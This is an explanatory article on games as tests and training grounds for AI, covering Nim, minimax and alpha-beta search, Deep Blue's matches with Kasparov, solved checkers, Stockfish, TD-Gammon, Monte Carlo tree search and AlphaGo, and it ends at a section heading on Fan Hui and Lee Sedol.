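# Games as tests and training grounds for AI, from chess and Go to poker

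## Why researchers test and train machines on games

Game playing is one of the oldest branches of research in artificial intelligence. It took shape around 1950, when the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Alan Turing each worked out how a computer might play chess. It has since spread to checkers, backgammon, Go, poker and other games that involve bluffing or negotiation. Researchers use games to measure how well a machine makes decisions and, increasingly, to teach it to make them through practice. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. People have long disputed how much one can conclude from such victories about decisions outside games.

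### A game small enough to solve

A game with three matches is enough to introduce most of the field's vocabulary. One pile has one match and another has two. Anna and Ben take turns, starting with Anna. On each turn, a player removes one or more matches from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. This is a small version of Nim, which Shannon (1950) used in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* as his example of a game with a simple, exact solution.

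The *state* of a game is everything that affects what can happen next. In this game, it is the two pile sizes and whose turn it is. In chess, the state includes facts that the board does not show, such as whether a king has moved and so lost the right to castle. A *move* turns one state into another. The *game tree* is a branching diagram of every possible move, every reply, and so on to the end of play. The tree for three matches contains five complete games.

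We can solve the game by working backwards from the endings. If Anna takes the single match, Ben takes both of the others and wins. If she takes both matches from the larger pile, Ben takes the one that remains and wins. But if she takes one match from the larger pile, each pile holds one match, so Ben has to take one and Anna takes the last. She can therefore force a win, but only with that first move. Shannon gave a general rule for Nim, in which a player writes the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can force a win. Here the piles of one and two are 01 and 10, so both counts are odd and Anna can win. After her correct move both piles are 01, so the counts are even and Ben loses if she keeps playing correctly.

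A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each situation. Anna could choose each of her three opening moves with probability one third, or she could always play the winning one. A *value function* estimates the expected final result from a given situation, using Shannon's numbers for the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value depends on how both sides play from there. Anna's starting position is worth +1 if both sides play their best moves, but 0 if both pick their moves at random. In random play, taking the single match wins half the time (average 0), taking one match from the larger pile always wins (+1), and taking both matches from the larger pile always loses (−1), so the average over the three moves is 0.

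*Search* means computing possible continuations before choosing a move. Chess has too many continuations to search to the end of the game. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves a side, which gives about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Chess programs therefore search only part of the way ahead and estimate the value of the positions where they stop.

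The match game is *zero-sum*, meaning one side's gains are exactly the other's losses. It is also a game of *perfect information*, because every player sees the whole state at every move. Chess has both properties, and Shannon noted that its only element of chance is the choice of who moves first.

That exception lets us add hidden information to the game. Say Anna and Ben decide who starts by having Anna close one or two matches in her fist and Ben guess how many. If he is right he starts, and if he is wrong she does. Since the player who starts can always win, the guess decides the game. The enlarged game has *imperfect information*, because Ben can't see part of the state (the contents of Anna's fist), and he can now exploit any predictable habit of hers. If she hides one match 70% of the time and Ben knows this, he will always guess "one", win 70% of the games and lose 30%, for an average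 net gain of 0.4 wins per game. That figure is the *exploitability* of Anna's policy, which is how much a perfectly adapted opponent could win on average against a fixed strategy. It drops to zero only if she hides one and two equally often. If Ben also guesses evenly, neither of them gains by changing only their own strategy, and game theorists call such a set of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*. The equilibrium for three matches takes a minute to work out, but finding even an approximate one for poker is a research problem.

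A machine can also learn the match game without anyone working out the tree. In *reinforcement learning*, it learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that lead to reward. If it starts with all three openings equally probable and is rewarded for wins, the opening that always wins will replace the others. What it learns depends on its opponent. If Ben plays at random, taking the single match still wins half the time, so the learner gets only a weak signal against that opening. The same opening never wins once Ben has learned to take both remaining matches. *Self-play* addresses this by having the system play copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

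### Why games were convenient

Shannon conceded that a chess program was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped it would help researchers tackle other problems, such as routing telephone calls, translating languages and making strategic decisions in simplified military operations. He argued that chess was the place to start because its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its discrete structure suits a digital computer. His last, philosophical reason was that people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanical or to narrow what they mean by the word.

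Turing and his friend David Champernowne had devised a chess program by 1948, but no computer of the day could run it, so in 1952 Turing worked through the instructions himself with pencil and paper. According to History of Information's *Turing Plays the First Programmed Chess Game on Paper*, he needed more than half an hour for each move, beat Champernowne's wife, who was a beginner, and lost to the computer scientist Alick Glennie. The program chose moves by adding up points. ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* lists 0.2 for each rank that a pawn had advanced, 0.5 for a check and a full point for a threat of mate. Even in an experiment this small and slow, nobody could dispute who had won each game. The makers of a program that translates a poem or advises a patient can't be as certain how well it has done.

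Chess also came with ranked opponents. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of the subject, stresses how much of the game's attraction lay in what people had built around it: a standard notation, an archive of recorded games, tournaments with settled procedures and, by the 1960s, the Elo system, which gives each player a number based on results. Checkers, Nim and Go had clean rules too, but chess let researchers see a machine's progress against ranked players. In 1967 MacHack Six, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the first computer to beat a human in official tournament play.

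Games also let a program repeat trials quickly and without lasting harm. A computer can play a game, reset the board and play again, using only electricity and time. A hospital could not test decisions that quickly, or return its patients to their earlier condition after each one. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro, played about 300,000 games against itself in a month, which IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* puts at three times what most backgammon masters play in a lifetime. In 1992 TD-Gammon won 19 of 38 games at a World Cup of Backgammon event.

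Finally, researchers can easily adjust the difficulty. Shannon observed that changing how deeply a program calculates changes its strength. He also tried playing against an opponent that chose legal moves at random, and generally gave mate within four or five moves. Researchers can also simplify the task. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that played only the ending of king and rook against king, and could force mate.

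### The fruit fly comparison

Chess has been called the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly, a convenient animal that Thomas Hunt Morgan used to study heredity. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, imagined a critic telling Morgan in 1910 that elephants are far more useful than flies. McCarthy's Morgan answers that flies breed a generation in two weeks, eat little and live by the thousand in a bottle. McCarthy credited the slogan about chess to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have needed it to placate physicists annoyed at the computer time his chess match was using. McCarthy guessed that the slogan dated from 1966; Ensmenger gives 1965.

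McCarthy liked the comparison but thought computer chess had failed to live up to it. In 1989 he complained that its practitioners were mostly sportsmen and businessmen, who had little reason to publish how their programs worked. In *AI as Sport*, published a month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) wrote that if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies to race, they would have some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies". He pointed out that early programs had used versions of two human habits, which were to consider only promising moves and to drop a move quickly if something like it had just failed in a similar position. Tournament programmers abandoned both once hardware was fast enough to examine every move, and by McCarthy's account their programs then spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. He proposed holding tournaments under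 severe limits on computation, so that only better ideas could win.

Ensmenger criticises the choice of chess itself. The fruit fly drew geneticists towards the transmission of traits and away from embryology, and he argues that chess similarly drew AI researchers towards minimax, which looks ahead by assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for you. Minimax was easy to program and tolerant of mistakes, and it grew stronger as computers got faster. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely gave up the more selective methods that Shannon had preferred. Ensmenger concludes that the field gained much better chess but very little theory of human thought or computation.

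An article in Dr. Dobb's nevertheless defends the comparison of chess to the fruit fly, because chess ratings measured how far programs still had to go, and most of artificial intelligence lacked such a measure. Ensmenger grants that researchers adopted the fly partly because it suited the laboratory, so chess resembles it more closely than the people who coined the phrase may have realised. His criticism that chess was unproductive also applies less well to games in general. When he wrote, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs, and he reported that some researchers hoped Go, whose tree is too wide for minimax, would be more productive. It was, and Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, credits Go with two major changes in method. The first was Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, which samples continuations instead of examining them all. The second was the combination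 of that search with neural networks in AlphaGo.

Games can still misdirect research, as John McCarthy warned when he compared computer chess to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing. Researchers competing for a public score have an incentive to use whatever raises it soonest, which in chess was faster hardware.

### Yardstick, training data and model

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same game for different purposes. Those who use chess as a yardstick want to know how well a machine plays, and against whom. Deep Blue's match showed this for one opponent over six games. The match was much less useful as an experiment because, as Ensmenger notes, IBM took the machine apart straight afterward and never explained its workings to other researchers' satisfaction.

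A game can also supply training data. For this purpose, the final score matters less than the positions, choices and results from which a system can learn. TD-Gammon's month of self-play is an early example. Even very successful training on one task does not show whether there is any *transfer*, meaning an effect on performance at a different task. Researchers can find out only by measuring performance on the other task.

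Some researchers treat a game as a model that presents the difficulties of real decisions in a simpler form. Whether that works depends on which difficulties the game keeps. Chess players take turns, for instance, but McCarthy pointed out that ships in a naval battle all move at once. He thought one could learn something about simultaneous action from certain chess endings by treating the two kings as if they moved together, but no tournament would reward studying chess this way. The Computer History Museum objects more broadly that the field's founders inherited from Western philosophy a picture of intelligence as logic, and so picked games that exercise logic and leave out emotional, social and physical skill.

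Success in one of these uses is therefore no evidence of success in another. A program can top a game's ratings with methods that work only in that game. A game can provide excellent practice even if it barely resembles anything outside it. A game that accurately models a real conflict may be useless for measuring skill because nobody keeps rankings for it.

### What "unbiased" can mean

People sometimes call a game an unbiased environment for a learning machine, which can mean three different things. The first is that the machine learns only from games it has played itself, so it cannot pick up the habits of human players. The second is that its reward comes from the rules alone, with no human rating its play. The third is that the rules are exact, so the program it trains on is the game itself, whereas a driving simulator only approximates a road.

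A game can have exact rules while a program that plays it still relies on human judgement. In the chess program he outlined, Shannon counted a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five, and took off half a point for each doubled pawn, a figure he called merely his own rough estimate. Turing's 0.2 for an advancing pawn was a similar judgement. A system that learns entirely from the results of its own games needs no such numbers.

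But someone still chose the rules and the score. If whoever takes the last of the three matches loses instead of wins, the piles and legal moves stay the same, but Anna's old winning move now loses. She should instead take both matches from the larger pile, which used to lose at once. A machine trained on either version would play it perfectly, but could not detect which version its makers had wanted. Rules matter as much as scores. Shannon showed that if chess players could pass, one could prove that White can at least draw. White either has a winning move at the start or can pass, leaving Black with the mirror image of a position that has no winning move. Nobody has such a proof for chess as people actually play it.

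So "unbiased", said of a game, describes how the system gets its feedback. It does not describe whether the feedback rewards the right thing.

### Six games compared

Six games, including Go, Texas hold'em, Stratego and Diplomacy, account for most of the best-known results. In Go, players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points to surround territory. In Texas hold'em poker, each player holds two private cards and shares five face-up cards with the other players. In the "no-limit" version, a player may bet everything at any time. In Stratego, each of the two players commands 40 pieces and cannot see the ranks of the opponent's pieces. In Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then reveal their written orders simultaneously.

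The sizes of games are hard to compare because analysts count positions in one game, decision points in another, and nodes of the game tree in a third, so the figures are useful only as orders of magnitude.

| Game | Players | Hidden information | Size | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2 | None | About 10⁴³ positions and 10¹²⁰ lines of play, by Shannon's estimate | No |
| Go | 2 | None | About 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions; up to 361 moves at a turn | No |
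| Two-player no-limit hold'em | 2 | The opponent's two cards | About 10¹⁶¹ decision points at the stakes usual in computer competitions | No |
| Six-player no-limit hold'em | 6 | The private cards of five opponents | Larger than the two-player game at equal stakes | No |
| Stratego | 2 | The rank of each enemy piece until it is revealed in play | About 10⁵³⁵ nodes in the game tree | No |
| Diplomacy | 7 | Other players' orders until the reveal, and their private conversations | Up to 34 units on a map of 75 regions, all under orders at once | Yes, and it is central to play |

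A game's size is a poor guide to the kind of method it needs. Go and two-player hold'em have similar exponents when their sizes are written as powers of ten, but a Go program can judge a position from the board, while a poker program has to consider what its opponent might be holding and what its own bets reveal. The number of players also matters. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average if the players take turns in each seat, whatever the opponent does. With three or more players, that guarantee no longer holds, because two players can act in ways that hurt the third, and in Diplomacy they can agree to do so beforehand.

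## Chess: search, evaluation and Deep Blue

A chess program of the kind Shannon outlined combines search with an evaluation function that scores the positions where the search stops. Plaat, who worked on such programs for his thesis, remembers wondering, "Could intelligence be so simple?" Deep Blue used both search and evaluation, and so do the strongest chess engines of 2026.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

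Suppose you can play move A or move B, and your opponent has two replies to each. You have scored the four resulting positions, with higher numbers better for you.

| Your move | Scores after the opponent's two replies | What the move is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 or 9 | 2 |

Suppose move A guarantees you a score of 3, while another move leads to either 9 or 2, depending on your opponent's reply. Your opponent will choose the reply that gives you 2, so move A is better. Picking the move whose lowest score is highest is called minimax. In a deeper tree, the program starts from the final positions and works back, taking the lowest score wherever the opponent moves and the highest wherever you do.

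*Alpha-beta pruning* gets the same answer while examining fewer positions. Say the program has finished with A and found that it guarantees you 3. It turns to B and finds that the first reply leads to a 2. It can now stop, because the opponent can hold you to 2 if you play B. If the other reply leads to a 9, the opponent will avoid it, and if it leads to a −50, B is even worse. As it searches, the program keeps track of two numbers, called alpha and beta. Alpha is the score you are already sure of, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold you to. The program abandons any line that falls outside that range.

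The number of positions alpha-beta can skip depends on the order in which it examines the moves. If the program had started with B, it would have had to examine all four positions. With *b* moves in each position and a search *d* plies deep (a *ply* is one move by one player), minimax examines roughly *b*^*d* positions, and alpha-beta at its best examines roughly *b*^(*d*/2). A program that usually tries good moves first can therefore look about twice as far ahead while examining the same number of positions. According to the Computer History Museum, alpha-beta reduces the choices per position in chess from 38 to six, or sometimes three.

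IBM credits alpha-beta pruning to Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program there in the 1950s, but its account describes the scoring of unfinished positions, which is evaluation. Alpha-beta discards only moves that cannot affect the choice, whereas a program that ignores moves that look bad, as people do, will sometimes miss a brilliant one. Cray Blitz, which won the computer world championship in 1983, started out as a selective program of this kind. According to *Computer Chess and Search* (1991), a survey of the field, the time saved by selection was often not worth the risk, and the programmers gave it up once they had a faster computer.

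Even perfect pruning would not make a full search of chess feasible. It would reduce Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines of play to about 10⁶⁰, which would still take Deep Blue more than 10⁴⁴ years at 200 million positions a second. So the program still needs an evaluation function. Shannon started with the piece values described earlier, added a tenth of a point for each legal move a side has, and gave the king a value of 200 so that losing it would outweigh everything else. He also saw that such a formula is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula counts White as a queen ahead. He therefore wanted programs to apply it only once a position had gone quiet.

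### How Deep Blue worked

The Deep Blue project began with an interest in speed. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that he wanted to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle, the Bell Labs chess computer, about a thousand times faster. The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 of his chips, spread over the 30 nodes of an IBM supercomputer. Each chip could generate legal moves, evaluate positions and run its own alpha-beta search. In *A Gamut of Games* (2001), Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, compares the machine's 200 million positions a second with a human's two.

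In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) give several reasons for the machine's success besides its chips and parallel hardware. One was heavy use of search extensions, which followed some lines further than the rest to deal with Shannon's problem of the unfinished exchange. Another was a complex evaluation function. The design slides shown at the Hot Chips conference rank chip speed as secondary and set the goal of including every evaluation term found in chess books, along with terms for every known weakness of computers.

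The team also drew on a database of grandmaster games. Like other programs of its time, Deep Blue used stored opening moves and endgame tables, which give the correct result for positions with only a few pieces left. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time from August 1996 on testing the machine and improving its chess knowledge, and several other grandmasters played against it. Gerald Tesauro, who had written TD-Gammon, helped tune the evaluation function with his neural-network methods.

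### Two matches with Kasparov

Kasparov had easily beaten Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, in two fast games in 1989. In February 1996 he played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in a six-game match under tournament conditions, with a prize fund of $500,000. He lost the first game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under such conditions. He then studied the program's weaknesses, and won three of the remaining games and drew two to win the match 4–2.

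The rematch took place in Manhattan from 3 to 11 May 1997, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. He won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last in 19 moves, giving Deep Blue the match by 3½–2½. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's own website, stresses that IBM's programmers and chess experts could alter the machine between games.

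Most of the dispute concerns game 2. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and instead played a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov with no counterplay. Kasparov believed that only the best players could have found this move. He later resigned, and analysts on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw by perpetual check. He could not see how a machine that found the bishop move could miss a draw he called easy, and he suggested that people might have been choosing its moves.

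Schaeffer and Plaat explain both moves by the limit on Deep Blue's search depth. Deep Blue usually spent about three minutes on a move, but here it spent about 15, because the score of the move it had first preferred fell as the search went deeper. The search reached far enough to find the benefits of the bishop move, but the perpetual check was a few plies too deep, so neither move requires a grandmaster's secret help to explain it. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, was furious at the suggestion of cheating, and IBM rejected it.

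Kasparov's other complaints do not depend on anyone having cheated. Later that month he wrote in *Time* that IBM had controlled the site and the playing conditions, that the atmosphere was hostile, and that he had still not received the complete printouts of the machine's calculations. Schaeffer and Plaat grant that he had a point, since IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor, and so paid the officials, but they add that this had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. Kasparov challenged IBM to ten more games under an independent organiser. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, IBM retired the machine and moved its designers to other work.

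Even the last game is hard to interpret as a test of chess strength. On his seventh move Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake, which Schaeffer and Plaat attribute to playing two moves in the wrong order. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* describes the move as a gamble. Kasparov knew that White could reply with a strong sacrifice, but assumed that the line was missing from Deep Blue's opening book and that the computer would not play it.

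Researchers call a program *superhuman* if it is reliably better than the strongest human players under stated match conditions. Deep Blue's one-point win over Kasparov did not establish that. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and that a player with a different style, such as Anatoly Karpov, might have given Deep Blue trouble.

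### Beating people and solving a game

Shannon pointed out that with correct play every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. He imagined two perfect players who look at the board for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw. To *solve* a game is to find out which result perfect play leads to, and this is much harder than beating people.

Checkers shows that a program can outplay every human long before the game is solved. Schaeffer's program Chinook challenged Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley won narrowly in 1992, but he fell ill during the 1994 rematch and died eight months later, so they never settled which of them was better. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player. Eleven years later, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect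 play by both sides leads to a draw.

They solved the game *weakly*, meaning that they know the result and a strategy that achieves it from the starting position. A *strong* solution would give the correct result for every possible position, as Shannon's binary rule does for Nim. For some games, people know only the result. In Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, the first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows how.

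Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the team worked both backward from the end of the game and forward from the start. To work backward, they computed the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, then three, and by 2005 they had a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Each new position leads eventually to a repetition, which is a draw, or to a capture, after which the result is already known. To work forward, another program kept a tree of moves and replies and sent the unresolved positions to other computers, about 50 in the final year, which searched until they reached positions in the database. Checkers players must capture when they can, so the number of pieces drops quickly.

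The proof leaves out most positions for the same reason that alpha-beta could ignore the 9. Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves. The team showed that one of them leads to a draw. For each of the other six, they needed only one White reply that stops Black from winning and could ignore the alternatives. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, about one in every five million in the game. Chinook's evaluation function helped decide which positions to examine first, but the finished proof contains no estimates.

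The proof rests on a computation too long for anyone to check by hand. Schaeffer and colleagues verified their results as they went, had some of them confirmed independently, and found no errors when they compared the main lines with human analysis. The proof guarantees that the program will never lose, but it does not always show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. A player that is perfect in this sense could therefore beat ordinary people less often than an imperfect one.

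The same team estimated that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, so the number of positions in checkers is roughly the square root of the number in chess. They expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time unless someone invented new technology. Chess engines now beat every human player, but nobody knows yet whether White can force a win.

### Did chess reveal general intelligence?

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, believed that search guided by rules of thumb could solve all of the field's problems, and they saw chess as an ideal example. On that view, a program that beat the world champion should have been a large step towards general intelligence. In 1997 *Newsweek* put Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov on its cover with the headline "The Brain's Last Stand".

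But Deep Blue could only play chess, and its makers did not claim that it was intelligent. They said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would have the sense to run out and the machine would stay where it was. Deep Blue's strength at chess was therefore not a sign of wider ability, although it would be in a person, since people who play chess well can usually also read, plan a journey and leave a burning building.

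Critics say that Deep Blue won by brute force. The Computer History Museum argues that computer chess had become a problem of computer design by the 1980s, and that Deep Blue used mostly the same software techniques as programs from 20 years earlier, on much faster hardware. McCarthy's complaint about racing fruit flies was similar.

Few programs have relied on speed more than Deep Blue did, but Schaeffer and Plaat thought its evaluation function had improved more than anything else since the 1996 match against Kasparov. IBM doubled the machine's speed and reworked its chess knowledge before the 1997 rematch. It is hard to say how much each change contributed to Deep Blue's win, because Kasparov never played a version with only one of them.

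Chess taught researchers how much apparent judgement search can produce when the evaluation is good enough. *Computer Chess and Search* cites an earlier tournament win by Belle as perhaps the best evidence that searching deeper more than makes up for missing knowledge, and adds that artificial intelligence researchers in 1991 were still reluctant to believe it. In Game 2, Kasparov saw "a very human sense of danger" in Deep Blue's restraint, which the programmers traced to 15 minutes of calculation.

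Some of the techniques proved useful outside games. Satellite navigation uses a related kind of search to find routes, and a bioinformatics company adopted the checkers team's methods for reading very large databases quickly. Schaeffer told the Associated Press (2007) that solving checkers was not going to revolutionise the world.

### How strong engines work now

Modern engines have kept alpha-beta search but replaced the hand-built evaluation. The clearest case is Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers. Until August 2020, it scored positions with formulas that experts had written and tuned, much as Shannon had proposed. Its developers then added a small neural network to score positions, an idea from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained the network on millions of positions that a search of moderate depth had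 already scored. The network thus learns to estimate the result of a search without running it.

An evaluation function has to be fast because a chess program runs it millions of times a second. A typical move changes only a square or two, so Stockfish reuses most of what its neural network computed for the last position and updates only the parts affected. The network runs on an ordinary processor. In a test of 60,000 games against the version with the hand-built evaluation, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points. The developers removed the hand-built evaluation entirely in Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024.

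On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second, about two and a half times as many as Deep Blue. Its developers say it is also stronger than any human on old or low-end computers. This is better evidence than the 1997 match that good evaluation and selective search can replace raw speed.

Stockfish 19, the 2026 release, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than its predecessor. Its developers trained it on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns by self-play like DeepMind's AlphaZero. People still decide which features of the board Stockfish's network receives as input. In version 18 they added information about which pieces are under threat, and in version 19 they removed some of it as redundant and added features for pairs of pawns.

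## Go: AlphaGo, AlphaZero and learning by self-play

Leela Chess Zero learned chess with methods that DeepMind first developed for Go. The approach that beat Kasparov at chess had hardly worked in Go.

### Why chess methods failed at Go

Stones in Go don't move once placed, but a player can capture a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimated that a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. Following every sequence of four moves from one position therefore means examining about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. At Deep Blue's speed, this would take less than a hundredth of a second for chess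 and about 20 seconds for Go. Alpha-beta pruning reduces both numbers of positions, but the number for Go is still much larger.

The width of the tree would matter less if a program could judge the positions where its search stops. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a rough but useful estimate. In Go, every stone is the same, and a group that looks strong may already be lost because of a fight that will take place 50 moves later. Programmers never found a formula for Go that worked as well as Shannon's piece values had for chess. Alpha-beta search had produced superhuman programs for chess, checkers and Othello, but it was ineffective in Go.

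### TD-Gammon and temporal-difference learning

A program may be able to learn an evaluation function that nobody can write by hand. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon showed this for backgammon in the early 1990s. It used a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that training changes gradually to improve its outputs. The network estimated how the game would end from a given position. To choose a move, TD-Gammon compared the estimates for the positions it could reach with its dice roll. It used the same network to play both sides.

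The "TD" stands for *temporal-difference* learning, an idea that goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Suppose the network puts your chance of winning at 60% before a turn and 70% after it. The second estimate is probably better because it comes closer to the end of the game, so training moves the first estimate towards it, perhaps to 61%. In the final position, the actual result replaces the network's estimate. Over many games, information about who won spreads backwards from the endings to the middle of the game and then to the opening.

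Silver and colleagues credit temporal-difference learning with superhuman play in backgammon. TD-Gammon's even score at the World Cup event was not enough to show superhuman play, but it was early proof that a program could reach expert level mainly by playing itself.

For a long time, programs that learned by self-play as TD-Gammon had done played Go weakly, even on small boards. Backgammon's dice probably helped TD-Gammon by leading to positions that neither side would have chosen, which exposed it to a wide range of situations. Go has no dice, so a program that always plays the moves it rates highest against itself can keep producing much the same game.

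### Monte Carlo tree search

The first big advance in computer Go was to estimate the value of a position by playing many fast games from it to the end, choosing moves more or less at random, and counting who wins. Researchers call these fast games *rollouts*. If Black wins 60 out of 100, the position probably favours Black. This method avoids having to score an unfinished game, which is much harder than scoring a finished one.

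Rollouts alone were enough for superhuman play in backgammon and Scrabble, but in Go they produced only weak amateur play. One problem is that random opponents usually miss obvious replies, so a crude threat looks like an excellent move.

Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, deals with this by recording the results in a tree and using them to decide where to look next. Each simulation has four steps:

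1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, at each point choosing a move that has done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. It plays a rollout from there to the end of the game.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move on the path it took.

The choice in the first step resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, which *AlphaGo is born* (2016) names as the inspiration for the method. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited supply of coins between the machine that has paid best and machines tried only once or twice. Each legal move in the tree is like one of these machines. As simulations accumulate, a strong reply to a crude threat wins more often, so the program visits it more often, and the average result of the threat falls. With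 unlimited simulations, the search would arrive at perfect play.

Plaat recalls how much the new method upset researchers who had grown up with minimax, because it deliberately skipped moves. Yet in Go it worked far better than minimax and brought programs up to strong amateur level, where they stayed for years. Crazy Stone, one of the best, still needed several *handicap stones*, or free moves at the start, to compete with professionals.

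### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. DeepMind trained them in three stages.

In the first stage, a network learned to predict strong players' moves from 30 million positions in human games on an online Go server. It was right 57% of the time on positions not seen in training, compared with 44% for the best result from other groups. The team also trained a much simpler predictor for use in rollouts. It was right only 24% of the time, but it chose a move in two microseconds, while the large network took three milliseconds.

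In the second stage, a copy of the large network improved by self-play. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not become good only at beating the latest one. A win earned +1 and a loss −1. Training made all the network's moves in a game slightly more likely after a win and slightly less likely after a loss. This is a crude way to assign credit, since a lost game can contain good moves, but the errors tend to average out over many games. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that had only imitated people. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

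The third stage produced a *value network*, which predicted the winner from a given position. When the team first trained one on complete human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on just one position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. A single estimate from this network was nearly as accurate as rollouts with the strong self-play network and took one 15,000th of the computation.

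During a game, AlphaGo chose its moves by tree search. When the search added a position to the tree, the network trained on human moves gave each legal move a probability, and the program scored the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast rollout. After the last simulation, the program played the move that the search had visited most.

The search did better with suggestions from the network that imitated people than with those from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player on its own. Silver and colleagues suspect that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the other network to concentrate on one.

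In tests against other Go programs, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games. A version that evaluated positions using only the value network still outplayed all the other programs. The version that combined the value network with simulated games won at least 95% of its games against other variants of AlphaGo.

### The selection rule

At every step down the tree, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the move's average result so far, and the other is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few visits. Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020), in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, give the rule in this form:

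score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move. P is the probability the network assigned to the move before any search. "Visits" counts how often the search has tried this move, and "total visits" counts how often it has tried any move from the same position. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

This example uses c = 1 and only two of the legal moves. Q here is a chance of winning between 0 and 1. The search has made 12 visits in total, and √12 is about 3.46.

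| Move | P | Q | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.6 × 3.46 / 11 = 0.189 | 0.689 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.1 × 3.46 / 3 = 0.115 | 0.665 |

The program tries A again, although B has the better results so far, because the network rated A much more highly and B's average comes from only two visits. In a real search, Q would change with each new result. If we hold it fixed, one more visit to A brings the scores to 0.680 for A and 0.670 for B, and a second brings them to 0.673 and 0.675, so the program then tries B.

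That visit shrinks B's bonus, so the search immediately returns to A. But as visits build up, the bonuses shrink while the difference in Q remains. If B is better by 0.05, it catches up with A after about 400 visits in total, and after 1,600 it has roughly 70% of them. The program plays the move with the most visits, so it will play B. The network's initial move probabilities determine where the search begins, but the search results can outweigh them if there is enough time.

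### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

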